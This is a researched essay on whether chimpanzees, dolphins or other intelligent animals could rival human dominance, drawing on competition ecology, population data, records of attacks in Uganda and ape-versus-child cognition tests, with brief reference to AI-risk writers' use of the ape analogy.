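# Whether Chimpanzees, Dolphins or Other Clever Animals Threaten Human Dominance

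## The claim that no other animal rivals humans

Humans live on every continent and have far more say than any other animal over which species keep their land. People often say that this dominance is secure because even the next most intelligent species, which most of them take to be the chimpanzee or the bottlenose dolphin, is too far behind humans in intelligence to threaten it. The idea is at least as old as evolutionary biology. In *The Descent of Man and Selection in Relation to Sex* (1871), Charles Darwin called man "the most dominant animal that has ever appeared on this earth" and wrote that all other highly organised forms had yielded before him.

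Much of the recent discussion comes from writers on artificial intelligence, who use apes as a warning about machines, but their claims about apes can be judged separately. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, opens a chapter of *Human Compatible* (2019) with the gorilla. He writes that around ten million years ago the gorilla's ancestors accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He attributes human control over other species to intelligence. He told the NZ Herald that once humans came along, so much more intelligent than gorillas and chimpanzees, it was "game over". In a podcast interview, Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, he granted that chimpanzees beat people at remembering strings of digits. (His figure of twenty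 digits looks high; the best-known touchscreen experiments stopped at nine numerals.) But he said this advantage does not let them control us, and that what matters in the end is that people could drive chimpanzees extinct and not the reverse.

In a 2015 TED talk, transcribed on Amara, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had not "flicked the off-switch to humanity", since they had reasons to. He answered that humans are "an intelligent adversary", able to anticipate threats and plan around them. He said that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong, pound for pound, as a fit man, yet the fate of chimpanzees depends more on what people do than on what chimpanzees do.

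Bostrom's appeal to foresight doesn't fully explain the case of chimpanzees. Foresight defeats a rival that tries something, and no chimpanzee has tried to remove humanity or, as far as anyone can tell, had the idea. If intelligence explains why they haven't, it is mostly because chimpanzees cannot conceive of or organise such an attempt, and much less because humans are vigilant. Bostrom's answer fits the Neanderthals better, since they made weapons and could presumably have planned a raid.

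These remarks combine the claim that no other species threatens human dominance with an explanation, that humans are more intelligent. Edoardo Campanella, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, does this in one sentence of a 2024 Taipei Times article, where he writes that humans developed much bigger brains, "leading to effective world domination". But the claim could be true even if the explanation is false. If chimpanzees matched people at every puzzle a psychologist could set, but still lived in small groups, kept no records and ate mostly fruit, they would probably be no threat, and a gap in intelligence could not be the reason. The explanation also matters for the future, because predicting what would turn an animal into a rival requires knowing what made humans dominant, which the claim alone does not cover.

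### What the words mean

"Intelligence" is the most problematic term. Russell told CNN that for most of his field's history, a system has counted as intelligent if its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. That definition suits engineers, but here it makes the explanation circular. If intelligence is the ability to get what one wants, then "humans get their way because they are intelligent" comes close to "humans get their way because they get their way". The explanation has content only if researchers can measure intelligence without first looking at who gets their way. The usual candidate is individual problem solving, meaning how well one animal or person copes with problems, especially unfamiliar ones, by learning and reasoning.

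A society's abilities differ from those of its individual members. A farmer who drives chimpanzees off a field with a rifle did not invent the rifle and could not make one, let alone the steel and powder. Thousands of people, most of them now dead, contributed to that ability. It took individual intelligence at many stages, but no one could predict the rifle from a test of the farmer's intelligence. In other animals too, living in a group can change what an individual needs to work out. Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025), in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality*, treat cognition as a means of resolving uncertainty and point out that group living can remove some of that uncertainty, and so some of the need for cognition.

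In ecology, two species compete when the presence of one lowers the growth or survival of the other because both need the same limited resource. Lions compete with human hunters when they take antelope the hunters were counting on, but a lion that eats a person is acting as a predator.

How much two species compete depends largely on how far their niches overlap. A niche is the set of foods, places and conditions that a species needs and uses. Some anthropologists use the word more broadly. *Evolving Belief, Evolving Minds* includes the social setting, and lists intense cooperation, complex technology and networks of exchange among the marks of a human niche that emerged over the last two million years. The narrower sense suggests a reason, unrelated to intelligence, why apes don't threaten humans. According to *The evolution of language by sexual selection*, chimpanzees and bonobos (the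 chimpanzee's sister species) lived mainly in tropical rain forest during those two million years, while the human genus lived mainly on savannah. If so, the two lineages may have had little to compete for during much of their history.

Dominance here means the ability of one species to prevail over others in conflicts about land, food and survival. It does not mean population size, by which ants would far outrank people, or the rank of one chimpanzee over another, which primatologists also call dominance.

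Another species is a competitive threat to humanity if it could realistically reduce the world's human population, drive people out of whole regions for good or take control of decisions from them. A chimpanzee can maim an adult or kill a child, and animals that strip a village's fields or take the catch from a fishing fleet's nets can deprive a community of its income or even make it move away. But a species can attack many people or ruin a village without threatening humanity as a whole.

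Humans harm chimpanzees as individuals, as communities and as a species. People shoot single chimpanzees, clear the forests that communities live in, and have helped to reduce the species to a few hundred thousand animals at most, compared with more than eight billion humans.

People who say that "no other species" rivals humans have clever animals in mind, but the phrase literally includes microbes. A new virus can kill millions of people, so a species can do damage on the largest scale without any intelligence.

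### The reasoning in steps

A 2024 wiki page from a research group that studies the future of AI, AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, lays out the reasoning as premises on the way to a conclusion about machines. Applied to animals alone, the reasoning comes to this:

1. When humans and another species come into conflict, humans usually prevail.
2. They prevail because of their superior cognitive ability.
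3. Every other species is far behind humans in that ability.
4. So no other species is a competitive threat to humans.

According to AI Impacts, humans prevail in the sense that they tend to get their way when they and animals want the same land. Researchers can test this premise with ecological records of who ends up with the land, whose numbers rise and how many of each side the other kills. The premise looks safest for large animals that breed slowly, including every ape and every dolphin. It is weaker for rats, mosquitoes and grain weevils, which have survived centuries of human efforts to get rid of them. This premise alone provides most of the support for the conclusion about the present day, because if people win nearly every serious conflict with clever animals, no clever animal is a rival now, whatever the reason people win.

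The premise that humans dominate because of their intelligence is far more doubtful. Darwin credited human superiority not only to intellect but also to the build of the body and to social habits that lead people to help one another. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* explains the idea of a "cognitive niche", in which humans succeed in so many environments mainly by thinking, but adds that cooperation is also central to the human way of life. AI Impacts lists a more direct objection, that human dominance plausibly comes from the ability to communicate and to store information in culture and artifacts rather than from individual minds.

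In the talk on Amara, Bostrom accepts that accumulated technology is the proximate cause of modern productivity, but he argues that the ultimate cause is the brain. He compares the physicist Edward Witten with Kanzi, an ape who had learned some 200 symbols. Kanzi was a bonobo, though Bostrom counts him among the chimpanzees. Bostrom says their brains are "basically the same thing", with Witten's a little larger and perhaps wired a little differently, and that only about 250,000 generations separate them from a common ancestor. In his view, some fairly minor changes to the mind made everything else possible.

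That may well be right about what had to come first, but it does not show that a better mind is enough. Bostrom says that if the Earth were a year old, the human species would be ten minutes old and the industrial era would have begun two seconds ago. For nearly all of those ten minutes, people had human brains and no industry. They still spread over most of the world and hunted very large animals, but the power Russell describes, to decide whether gorillas have a future at all, is much younger than the human brain.

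Human cleverness may also be partly a product of the culture it is supposed to explain. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that humans evolved their unusual cognitive abilities because natural selection favoured passing on culture efficiently. Evidence on how knowledge builds up over generations, and on how people cooperate in large groups, therefore bears directly on this premise. So does the record of other animals. AI Impacts observes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths, yet it isn't clear that elephants have dominated moths in any sense.

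Whether every other species is far behind humans depends on what one measures. Darwin thought the mental gap was immense, but a difference of degree and not of kind. In *The Descent of Man*, he judged it smaller than the gap between an ant and a scale insect, which sucks sap and never moves once attached. Other living insects have mental abilities between those two, but no living species falls between humans and apes, which Darwin attributed to the extinction of intermediate forms. If he was right, humans look so far ahead partly because their nearest competitors died out, and the fossil record of other human species is relevant evidence.

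More recent writers are similarly divided. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* calls the differences in intelligence and language extreme, while *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports that researchers have now found most of the supposedly unique human capacities in other species, on a continuum with humans at the top. Both descriptions can be true, since humans could be far ahead of other species on that continuum. Giving apes, dolphins and people comparable problems is the natural way to measure the gap, though Hahn and colleagues observe that such research often looks for human-like abilities in animals, when an animal's mind has to deal with the choices in its own life.

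Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only with two further assumptions. The first is that "cognitive ability" means the same thing throughout the argument. If humans prevail because of what their societies can do, an ape's score on a memory test is little evidence of whether apes are a threat, and the comparison has to be between societies. The second is that superior cognition is necessary for dominance. If it is only one route to dominance, a far less intelligent species could still become a threat through, for example, sheer numbers or fast breeding. The human case alone cannot settle whether superior cognition is necessary, because it is a single case. (The argument about machines instead assumes that superior cognition is sufficient.)

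### Chimpanzees and bottlenose dolphins

Chimpanzees live in forest and wooded savannah across equatorial Africa, from Senegal to Tanzania. They eat mostly fruit but also hunt monkeys. A community usually has about 20 to 150 members, who split into small parties to feed and then meet again. Males stay in the community they were born in, while most females move to another at adolescence. The males patrol their borders together and sometimes kill neighbours. Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans, and common estimates put the split between their line and ours at six to eight million years ago. Bostrom's 250,000 generations, at 25 years each, come to a little over six million years. Russell's figure is ten million years because he refers to the gorilla's line, which branched off earlier.

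Common bottlenose dolphins live in temperate and tropical seas worldwide, some in bays and estuaries and some far from land, and feed mainly on fish and squid. Their groups, like chimpanzee parties, change membership often, sometimes within the hour. In Shark Bay, Western Australia, males of a closely related species form alliances of two or three to keep hold of females, and these alliances join others against rival males. Dolphins' closest living relatives on land are hippopotamuses. The last ancestor dolphins shared with humans was a land mammal that lived more than 90 million years ago, so large brains evolved separately in the two lines. Dolphins have no hands and cannot live ashore, so they have no use for farmland, and any competition with people is mostly over fish.

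## Where people and animals compete, and how much harm animals do

A chimpanzee that strips a mango tree leaves less fruit for the farmer who planted it, even if the two never meet. Ecologists call this exploitation competition, in which one side loses only because the other uses up something both need. If the farmer drives the chimpanzee off with stones, that is interference competition, which means attacking rivals or keeping them out. A species can win by exploitation without noticing that it has a rival, as when a family clears an acre of forest to grow maize and chimpanzees lose the use of that land.

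### The competition equations

Ecologists usually start from a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka, an American mathematician, and Vito Volterra, an Italian one, worked out separately in the 1920s and early 1930s. For species 1 the equation is

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(K₁ − N₁ − a₁₂N₂)/K₁

and for species 2 it is

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(K₂ − N₂ − a₂₁N₁)/K₂

- N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each species, and dN₁/dt is the speed at which N₁ is changing.
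- r₁ is the growth rate per head that species 1 would have with plenty of room and no rivals.
- K₁ is the carrying capacity, the number of species 1 that the place could support if species 2 were absent.
- a₁₂ is the competition coefficient. It measures how much one member of species 2 holds back species 1, in units of one extra member of species 1. If a₁₂ is 0.5, two newcomers of species 2 cost species 1 as much room as one more of its own kind.

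The term in brackets is the room that species 1 has left. The species' population grows when this term is positive and shrinks when it is negative.

Suppose species 1 is at its carrying capacity, so that N₁ = K₁, and a few members of species 2 arrive. Species 2 can increase only if K₂ is larger than a₂₁K₁. Likewise, species 1 can increase from small numbers when species 2 is at its carrying capacity only if K₁ is larger than a₁₂K₂. If both species can increase when rare, they coexist. If only one can, it excludes the other, which is called competitive exclusion. If neither can, the winner depends on their starting numbers.

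In a hypothetical place where K₁ = 1000, K₂ = 200 and both coefficients are 0.5, species 1 can persist because 1000 is more than 0.5 × 200 = 100. Species 2 cannot, because 200 is less than 0.5 × 1000 = 500. Its numbers fall to zero, and species 1 settles at 1000. The two species do equal damage per head, but species 2 disappears because the place supports five times as many of species 1.

If the two species ate almost entirely different foods, both coefficients might be 0.01. Species 2 passes this time, because 200 is more than 0.01 × 1000 = 10, and species 1 passes even more easily. Species 1 settles at about 998 and species 2 at about 190, each slightly below the number it would reach alone.

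With these carrying capacities, species 2 is safe as long as a₂₁ stays below 0.2. To drive out species 1, it would also need a₁₂ to be above 5, so that each of its members reduced species 1's growth more than five extra members of species 1 would. A species with a small carrying capacity has to be very harmful per head to displace one with a large one.

The equations have no term for intelligence. It can affect the outcome only through the quantities they do include, for instance by letting a species eat new foods, which raises its K, or by increasing the harm it does to rivals. Exclusion doesn't require intelligence. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, on the same food, and one died out.

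The equations omit disease, hunting and the chance events that can wipe out a small population. They also omit learning, since the coefficients stay fixed even if an animal discovers that maize is good to eat. The most important omission here is that K₂ is constant, although people change it by clearing land. In the case where both coefficients are 0.01, suppose that species 1 cuts down forest until K₂ drops from 200 to 10. Species 2 can then no longer survive, even though the two species share little food. People also raise their own K. If farming lifted K₁ from 1000 to 20,000, a₂₁K₁ would reach 200 and species 2 would again disappear, even if its forest were left intact.

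### How many there are

Two projections of the human population for July 2026 differ by more than a hundred times the total number of chimpanzees. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projected 8.2 billion people, while StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations figures, projected 8.30 billion.

Surveyors estimate chimpanzee numbers by counting the nests the animals build each night. *Pan troglodytes* (Humle, Maisels and colleagues, 2016), the chimpanzee's entry in the IUCN Red List of threatened species, gives figures for four subspecies that add up to between 345,000 and 470,000. Other estimates fit that range. A.P.E.S. Wiki's *Eastern Chimpanzee* gives 200,000 to 250,000 for the most numerous subspecies, and WCS's *Sweeping Census Provides New Population Estimate For Western Chimpanzees* gives 52,800 for West Africa. A.P.E.S. Wiki's *Central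 Chimpanzee* gives 128,760 for the central subspecies, with a margin of error that extends to 317,000. A total of about 400,000 is reasonable, which is one chimpanzee for every 20,000 or so people.

Newer estimates are higher than the 2003 estimate of 172,700 to 299,700 chimpanzees, but the species has not been multiplying. The newer figures include a large population in the northern Democratic Republic of Congo, in an area researchers had thought was outside the species' range. Humle and colleagues class the chimpanzee as Endangered and suspect its numbers will fall by more than half between 1975 and 2050.

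Common bottlenose dolphins are less at risk, and the Red List puts them in its safest category, Least Concern. *Common Bottlenose Dolphin*, from NAMMCO, an organisation of North Atlantic whaling and sealing countries, gives a minimum of 600,000 worldwide, and the charity Born Free gives about 750,000. Of the 90 species of whales, dolphins and porpoises, however, 24 per cent are in a threatened category, according to the IUCN Cetacean Specialist Group's *2 updated cetacean red list assessments published in March 2021* (2021).

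A species' total weight is a better guide than its numbers to how much food and land it takes up. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023) estimated in *The global biomass of wild mammals* that people weigh about 390 million tonnes in total and their livestock about 630 million. They put wild marine mammals at 40 million tonnes, with a plausible range of 20 to 80 million, and wild land mammals at about 20 million. The Weizmann Institute, where the team is based, notes that domestic pigs alone weigh nearly twice as much as all wild land mammals. The wild figures are rough, because researchers have population reports for only about 6 per cent of land mammal species and used a statistical model for the rest, but no plausible error would change the ranking.

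Fertiliser, fossil fuel and high-yielding crops have greatly increased the land's carrying capacity, and almost all of the increase has gone to people and their animals. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts the total weight of land mammals 100,000 years ago at about 120 million tonnes, nearly all of it wild. Mammals today weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. That growth is too large to have come only from humans and cattle taking over the wild animals' share.

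Chimpanzees breed slowly, which makes it hard for them to recover from losses. A mother whose infant survives waits an average of 4.6 to 7.2 years before her next birth. She may have as many as nine young in her life, but Humle and colleagues report that only a third survive infancy. That leaves at most three, and a population needs about two per female to stay stable. Bottlenose dolphins usually calve every three to six years. Women in societies without contraception typically give birth about every three years, and more of their children survive. In practice, a species' growth rate, r, determines how much killing it can survive, although r does not determine which species wins in the competition equations.

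### Crops, forest and fish

Chimpanzees and people compete mainly for land and the food on it. They compete for both in the Hoima district of western Uganda. *Molecular identification of Oesophagostomum spp. from 'village' chimpanzees in Uganda*, a study of parasitic worms, describes 256 to 319 chimpanzees spread over more than 600 square kilometres of farmland, villages and strips of degraded forest. The area has about 0.4 chimpanzees and 159 people per square kilometre, and the chimpanzees regularly enter fields to feed.

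We can apply the equations roughly to these densities if we suppose, for illustration, that unbroken forest there could hold two chimpanzees per square kilometre. A coefficient a₂₁ of 0.01 would then be enough to reduce them to 0.4, because 159 people, each taking a hundredth of the room one chimpanzee needs, would together take the room of about 1.6 chimpanzees. For chimpanzees to drive out the people, each chimpanzee would have to hold back human numbers as much as 80 extra people would. This calculation makes the model look more accurate than it is, since neither population was in balance and most of the human effect came from felling trees, which changes K₂ itself. It still shows that people can greatly reduce chimpanzee numbers even if each person does little harm, because there are so many people.

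Some chimpanzees get a fair amount of their food from farms. *Chimpanzees Share Forbidden Fruit* reports that a community of 12 to 22 animals at Bossou in Guinea took 17 kinds of crop from fields and orchards around its 15-square-kilometre range. Adult males were the most likely to share crops they had taken from exposed places. For *Wild Chimpanzees on the Edge* (2014), Krief, Cibot and colleagues set up video cameras at the edge of a maize plantation beside Kibale National Park in Uganda and recorded chimpanzees raiding it at night. Darkness presumably helps them avoid guards, so intelligence may make them more effective competitors here. But elephants and wild pigs also raid at night, and losing a few rows of maize doesn't reduce a human population.

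A few people can defend crops by interference, meaning that they chase off or attack the animals that feed there. *Savanna chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) crop feeding at Dindefelo, Senegal* describes a case from March 2023, when a field assistant near the village of Segou found two 15-year-old boys with six dogs stoning an adult male chimpanzee. They had chased him out of a mango tree, and he was hiding at the top of a fig tree. Four days later a villager reported a dead chimpanzee in the same orchard, possibly the same animal. Humle and colleagues report that farmers elsewhere have killed chimpanzees over crops, sometimes with poison.

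Chimpanzees have almost certainly vanished from Benin, Burkina Faso and Togo. *Ape Population Abundance Estimates*, a site-by-site list of surveys, records them as gone from four Ugandan forest reserves by about 2000. Competition for land is only part of the reason. Humle and colleagues rank poaching as the greatest threat to most chimpanzees, and hunting for meat is predation, not competition. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* estimates that people there ate 1.1 million tonnes of wild animals in 2022, more than half the combined weight of all mammals in the region's forests, by an earlier estimate. Disease is another cause, above all Ebola, which has killed large numbers of apes in Gabon and Congo.

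Dolphins and people compete for fish. WWF's *Common bottlenose dolphins* describes how the dolphins work together to herd prey to the surface, often close to shore, where people also fish. Some have learned to pull fish out of nets, so fishermen lose their catch and have to mend the nets. But dolphins eat far less fish than people catch. A dolphin of 200 kilograms eats perhaps 10 kilograms a day, so 700,000 of them would eat about 2.5 million tonnes a year, while fishing fleets take around 80 million tonnes from the sea. Much of what the dolphins eat is also too small, or of the wrong kind, to sell. Fishing gear, meanwhile, drowns many dolphins without the crew intending or noticing it.

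### Chimpanzee attacks

Muhorro, a town in the Kagadi district of western Uganda, has one of the worst records of chimpanzee attacks anywhere. Local leaders estimated that chimpanzees had attacked at least 80 children there over the years, with six confirmed deaths, according to *As forests vanish, chimpanzees are turning into human threat in Kagadi* (Serugo, July 2026). In March 2023 a chimpanzee snatched a two-month-old girl, Aroho Ahumuza, from her mother on the way to their garden, and she died of her injuries. In October 2025 chimpanzees came out of the forest and took Janet Kobusinge's five-month-old son, who was tied to her back as she worked among her beans. Searchers found him dead.

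The figure of 80 is an estimate by local leaders, and Serugo gives no starting date for it, so it doesn't give a reliable yearly rate. There is little reason to doubt the pattern, though. Nearly all the victims are children, and the attacks happen where farms meet the remaining forest. Conservationists blame the clearing of that forest, which has sent hungry chimpanzees after bananas, maize and cassava. Kuteesa Swaleh Kadoma, who runs the group Friends of Chimpanzees, told Serugo that chimpanzees driven off with stones may retreat and "later return to retaliate". If he is right, the animals remember an injury and act on it later, which would take some intelligence. But this is one man's interpretation, and a chimpanzee that comes back for bananas and meets a child could give the same impression.

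Bossou has had attacks as well as raids. The chimpanzee community there had fewer than ten members left by September 2024, but one of them killed a human infant that month. An angry crowd then ransacked the research station whose scientists study the animals.

An adult chimpanzee is dangerous at close range partly because it is strong, though popular accounts exaggerate its strength. Tests in the 1920s suggested that chimpanzees were three to four times as strong as men of the same weight. *The evolution of human fatigue resistance* casts doubt on those results because the methods were poor and later work did not reproduce them. According to *A Comparison of the Force‐Velocity Relationship of Bonobo and Human Muscle Fibers*, a later study found no difference in absolute strength, but did find that chimpanzee muscle performed better pound for pound.

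*Exceptional Evolutionary Divergence of Human Muscle and Brain Metabolomes* reports a more recent experiment in which 42 people, 5 chimpanzees and 6 macaques pulled on a handle to lift adjustable weights. The people, who included university basketball players and professional climbers, managed little more than half of what the other primates did. But *Jocks versus Geeks*, a commentary on the experiment, points out that the species carry their muscle in different places, that the apparatus may have given some of them better leverage, and that only the animals were pulling for food. Measurements of muscle itself suggest a smaller advantage. *Exploring the effects of skeletal architecture and muscle properties on bipedal standing* cites a figure for chimpanzee muscle of 1.35 times the maximum dynamic force of human muscle of the same size.

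Bostrom's claim that chimpanzees are "about twice as strong, pound for pound" as humans is at the high end of the credible range. An unarmed adult would probably still lose to a male chimpanzee, which also has long canine teeth. The chimpanzee loses its advantage against a group of people who stay out of reach, as happened to the chimpanzee in the fig tree at Segou.

### Orcas and boats

Orcas, the largest members of the dolphin family, began ramming sailing boats and breaking their rudders off Spain and Portugal in 2020. Crews have since reported hundreds of encounters, and several boats have sunk. This is the nearest thing to a campaign by clever animals against people, and newspapers often called it an orca uprising. One early theory held that a female had turned against boats after one injured her.

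Most researchers who have studied the behaviour think play is a better explanation. Young orcas do much of it, and the animals concentrate on the rudder and tend to lose interest when it breaks or the boat stops. They don't seem to want to hurt people. They have shown no interest in the sailors, even when a sinking yacht forced its crew into a life raft, and nobody died in the first five years of encounters.

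The behaviour seems to have spread from one orca to another, which is evidence of social learning, but it poses no threat to human control of the sea. This population has only about 40 animals, and the Red List classes it as Critically Endangered. It competes with people mainly for bluefin tuna. Some of these orcas take hooked tuna from fishing lines in the Strait of Gibraltar, and overfishing of the tuna in past decades left the orcas short of food.

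### Deaths from other animals

The animals that kill the most people are not the clever ones. The yearly death figures below are approximate. The World Health Organization is the source for the snake and dog figures, and for the malaria deaths that make up most of the mosquito figure.

| Animal | People killed per year | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes | more than 600,000 | malaria, dengue and other infections |
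| Snakes | 81,000 to 138,000 | venom |
| Dogs | about 59,000 | rabies |
| Elephants | several hundred, perhaps 1,000 | trampling and goring |
| Chimpanzees | no world count, probably a handful | bites |

Only the snakes and the two large mammals kill people directly. Mosquitoes transmit a parasite or a virus, and dog bites are fatal mostly because of rabies. The death toll from dogs is also high largely because there are roughly a billion of them. There are fewer than half a million elephants, about as many as chimpanzees, so an elephant is far more likely than a dog to kill someone in a given year. Elephants' size and appetite for crops explain most of these deaths, rather than their intelligence.

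Chimpanzees rank last partly because most of them live far from villages. Where they live among farms, as at Muhorro, each chimpanzee may be about as dangerous as an elephant.

Uganda had all of these problems in 2026. In the Kitgum district an elephant killed Rose Natyanaga, a mother of six, on 30 July, and another elephant attack that month injured a two-year-old girl. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reported that about 4,300 people there were waiting for compensation for crops and property. In October, allAfrica reported that two children in the Kitagwenda district had died after bites from what residents took to be stray dogs, which had also killed at least 60 goats. A family that loses its goats or its harvest may go hungry or take its children out of school, and a table of deaths doesn't include these harms.

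### Danger to a village and danger to humanity

Chimpanzees are a threat to people in Muhorro. They have killed children there, and parents now escort their children to the gardens and avoid sending them to water sources where chimpanzees often appear. The chimpanzees have therefore also taken something like territory. In ecological terms this is interference competition, and the chimpanzees are partly winning it in that small area.

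Chimpanzees are not a competitive threat to humanity as a whole, though. Suppose every chimpanzee in the world lived among farms and killed people at Muhorro's rate. If the six deaths there fell within ten years and about a hundred chimpanzees were responsible, the rate is six deaths a year for every thousand chimpanzees. A hundred is the top of the range that surveyors once gave for the nearby Kagombe reserve. At that rate, 400,000 chimpanzees would kill 2,400 people a year. Governments would treat that as an emergency, but the human population grows by almost 70 million a year. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, chimpanzees would kill less than half as many people as rabid dogs do now.

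The attacks also bring chimpanzees no lasting gain. A species that displaces another gains land and raises more young, as people did when they turned forest into farms. Muhorro's chimpanzees are raiding because their forest is shrinking, and each time they kill someone, people become more likely to shoot or relocate them.

Some residents of Muhorro want the government to move the chimpanzees to Kibale National Park. Others want it to lift the protection on some forest land so that they can farm it, which conservationists say would make the attacks worse. The Independent Uganda's *Restoring Bugoma-Budongo Corridor* (2026) puts the number of chimpanzees left in Uganda at about 5,000. People with guns could kill most of them if the law allowed it, but killing them is illegal there and in every other country where chimpanzees live. Families in Muhorro therefore live with a danger that other people,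 most of whom will never meet a wild chimpanzee, have decided not to remove by force.

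## How chimpanzees compare with people in tests of thinking

A chimpanzee that raids maize after dark, when the guards cannot see it, is clever, but the argument that chimpanzees are no threat requires only that they be far behind humans in thinking. Psychologists have tried to measure the gap by giving apes and people the same problems. In the best-known attempt, chimpanzees did as well as small children on problems about objects.

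### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested two accounts of how human minds differ from those of apes. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, larger brains made humans better at every kind of thinking, from memory to planning, so children should beat apes by a similar margin on every sort of task. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans differ from other apes mainly in their early skills for learning from and communicating with others, which children use to pick up most other human abilities. If this is right, there should be an age, before schooling has had much effect, when children are far ahead of apes in dealing with others but no better at dealing with objects.

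The team assembled 16 tasks, named the Primate Cognition Test Battery, and gave them to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children. The chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old and lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and the orangutans lived in a care centre in Indonesian Borneo. The children were two and a half, came from a German city and had been talking for about a year. Each subject spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days. In most tasks, an experimenter sat across a table, behind a clear panel or a mesh, and the subject chose a cup by pointing at it.

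In the transposition task, the experimenter hides a reward under one of three cups and then swaps the cups around. In the tool use task, the food is out of reach and the subject has to rake it in with a stick. In the social learning task, the experimenter shows the subject how to get a reward out of a plastic tube. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) repeated the battery with monkeys in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*. On the social learning task, they counted a success only if the subject used the demonstrator's method, so an ape that got the food by biting through the tube would score nothing.

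The table gives the percentage of correct responses that Herrmann and colleagues recorded.

| Task | What the subject has to do | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Spatial memory | remember which cups hold food | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Object permanence | work out where a hidden reward ended up | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Rotation | keep track of a cup as the tray turns | 55 | 56 | 46 |
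| Transposition | keep track of a cup as the cups change places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Relative numbers | pick the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Addition numbers | pick the larger amount after an addition | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Noise | tell from a rattle which cup holds food | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Shape | tell from a bump where the food is | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Tool use | rake in food with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
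| Tool properties | choose the tool that will work | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| **Social tasks** | | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Social learning | copy a way of opening a tube | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Comprehension | use a person's look, point or marker to find food | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Pointing cups | show a person which cup to open | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Attentional state | gesture where a person can see it | 59 | 34 | 26 |
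| Gaze following | look where a person looks | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Intentions | tell which cup a person was trying to open | 85 | 59 | 56 |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results strongly support the cultural intelligence hypothesis and give no support to the general intelligence hypothesis. The averages fit that conclusion, but the individual tasks fit it less well. Children clearly beat chimpanzees at using a rattle or a bump to find food and at choosing the right tool. Chimpanzees matched children in this group of tasks only because they did much better with the stick, which was tested in a single trial. Without the stick task, the physical averages would be about 73 per cent for children and 67 per cent for chimpanzees.

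Much of the social gap also comes from one task, copying a way to open a tube. This task had only three trials, but it makes up a third of the social average and accounts for about two thirds of the difference between children and chimpanzees. Without it, the children's lead shrinks from 38 points to about 20. That is still a large lead, although the children had none on one of the remaining tasks, showing a person which cup to open.

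Guessing also complicates the comparison, because subjects could get some answers right by luck on nine of the ten physical tasks but only two of the six social ones. A subject who picks at random between two cups, for example, will be right half the time. So the chimpanzees' scores of 68 on the physical tasks and 36 on the social ones don't mean that they understand objects twice as well as they understand people.

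Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may instead reflect children's better grasp of hidden causes in general, whether the cause is a peanut rattling in a cup or someone's intention.

These children were also only two and a half. The chimpanzees, whose average age was ten, handled the battery's problems about objects roughly as well as the children did, and any healthy human adult would get nearly all of those problems right. The results are therefore compatible with a very large gap between adults of the two species. They suggest that much of this gap opens after the age of two and a half, while children are growing quickly and learning from everyone around them.

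### Whether the comparison was fair

The children had spent their lives among people who point at things, name them and hand them over, unlike most apes in such studies. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that researchers have mistaken this difference in upbringing for a difference between species. They reviewed nine studies that reported a human advantage, including the 2007 one, and found that none had matched the apes and children in surroundings, preparation, recruitment or procedure. In all nine, the apes but not the children were in cages. Most of the children were volunteered by parents who had answered advertisements, while the apes were whichever ones a zoo or sanctuary had. The ages of the apes and children overlapped in only one of the studies.

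Tests that compare chimpanzees with people have themselves been compared to the intelligence tests that the United States Army gave its recruits a century ago. Recent immigrants scored lower on the Army tests than those who had lived in the country for years. One of the psychologists involved attributed this to the newcomers' inferior stock, when the obvious explanation was that they were less familiar with English and American customs.

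Two examples particularly weaken the claim that young children do better than apes in tests of pointing. In one study, about half of a group of one-year-olds pointed to a toy they couldn't reach without moving towards it, while none of ten apes gestured for food until they had gone as close to it as they could. But the toys were less than two metres away, while the food was six metres away. When a team including Leavens offered food to 166 chimpanzees at roughly the distance used with the children, about half of them signalled from where they were. In an earlier study, children had beaten a group of apes at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects. But two of those apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had grown up in human surroundings and did about as well as the children.

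Herrmann and colleagues had already answered some of these objections. Their apes had grown up in close contact with the people who fed them. In earlier studies, apes had shown no sign of doing better on these social tasks when another ape took the experimenter's place. The apes weren't frightened of the test either. They approached new people and objects more boldly than the children did, and boldness was unrelated to their social scores.

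Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, review later work that gives the standard test a little support. In a study that used 13 of its 16 tasks, chimpanzees raised by their mothers scored about the same as those raised by people in a nursery, and chimpanzees tested again two years later got broadly similar scores. But a nursery is very different from a family home, and a stable score doesn't make a test fair, since someone who takes an exam twice in a foreign language may get the same poor mark both times. Schubiger and colleagues also report that chimpanzees find hidden food more easily when the experimenter's cues are competitive than when they are cooperative, which suggests that the friendly helper in the standard test makes them seem less capable than they are.

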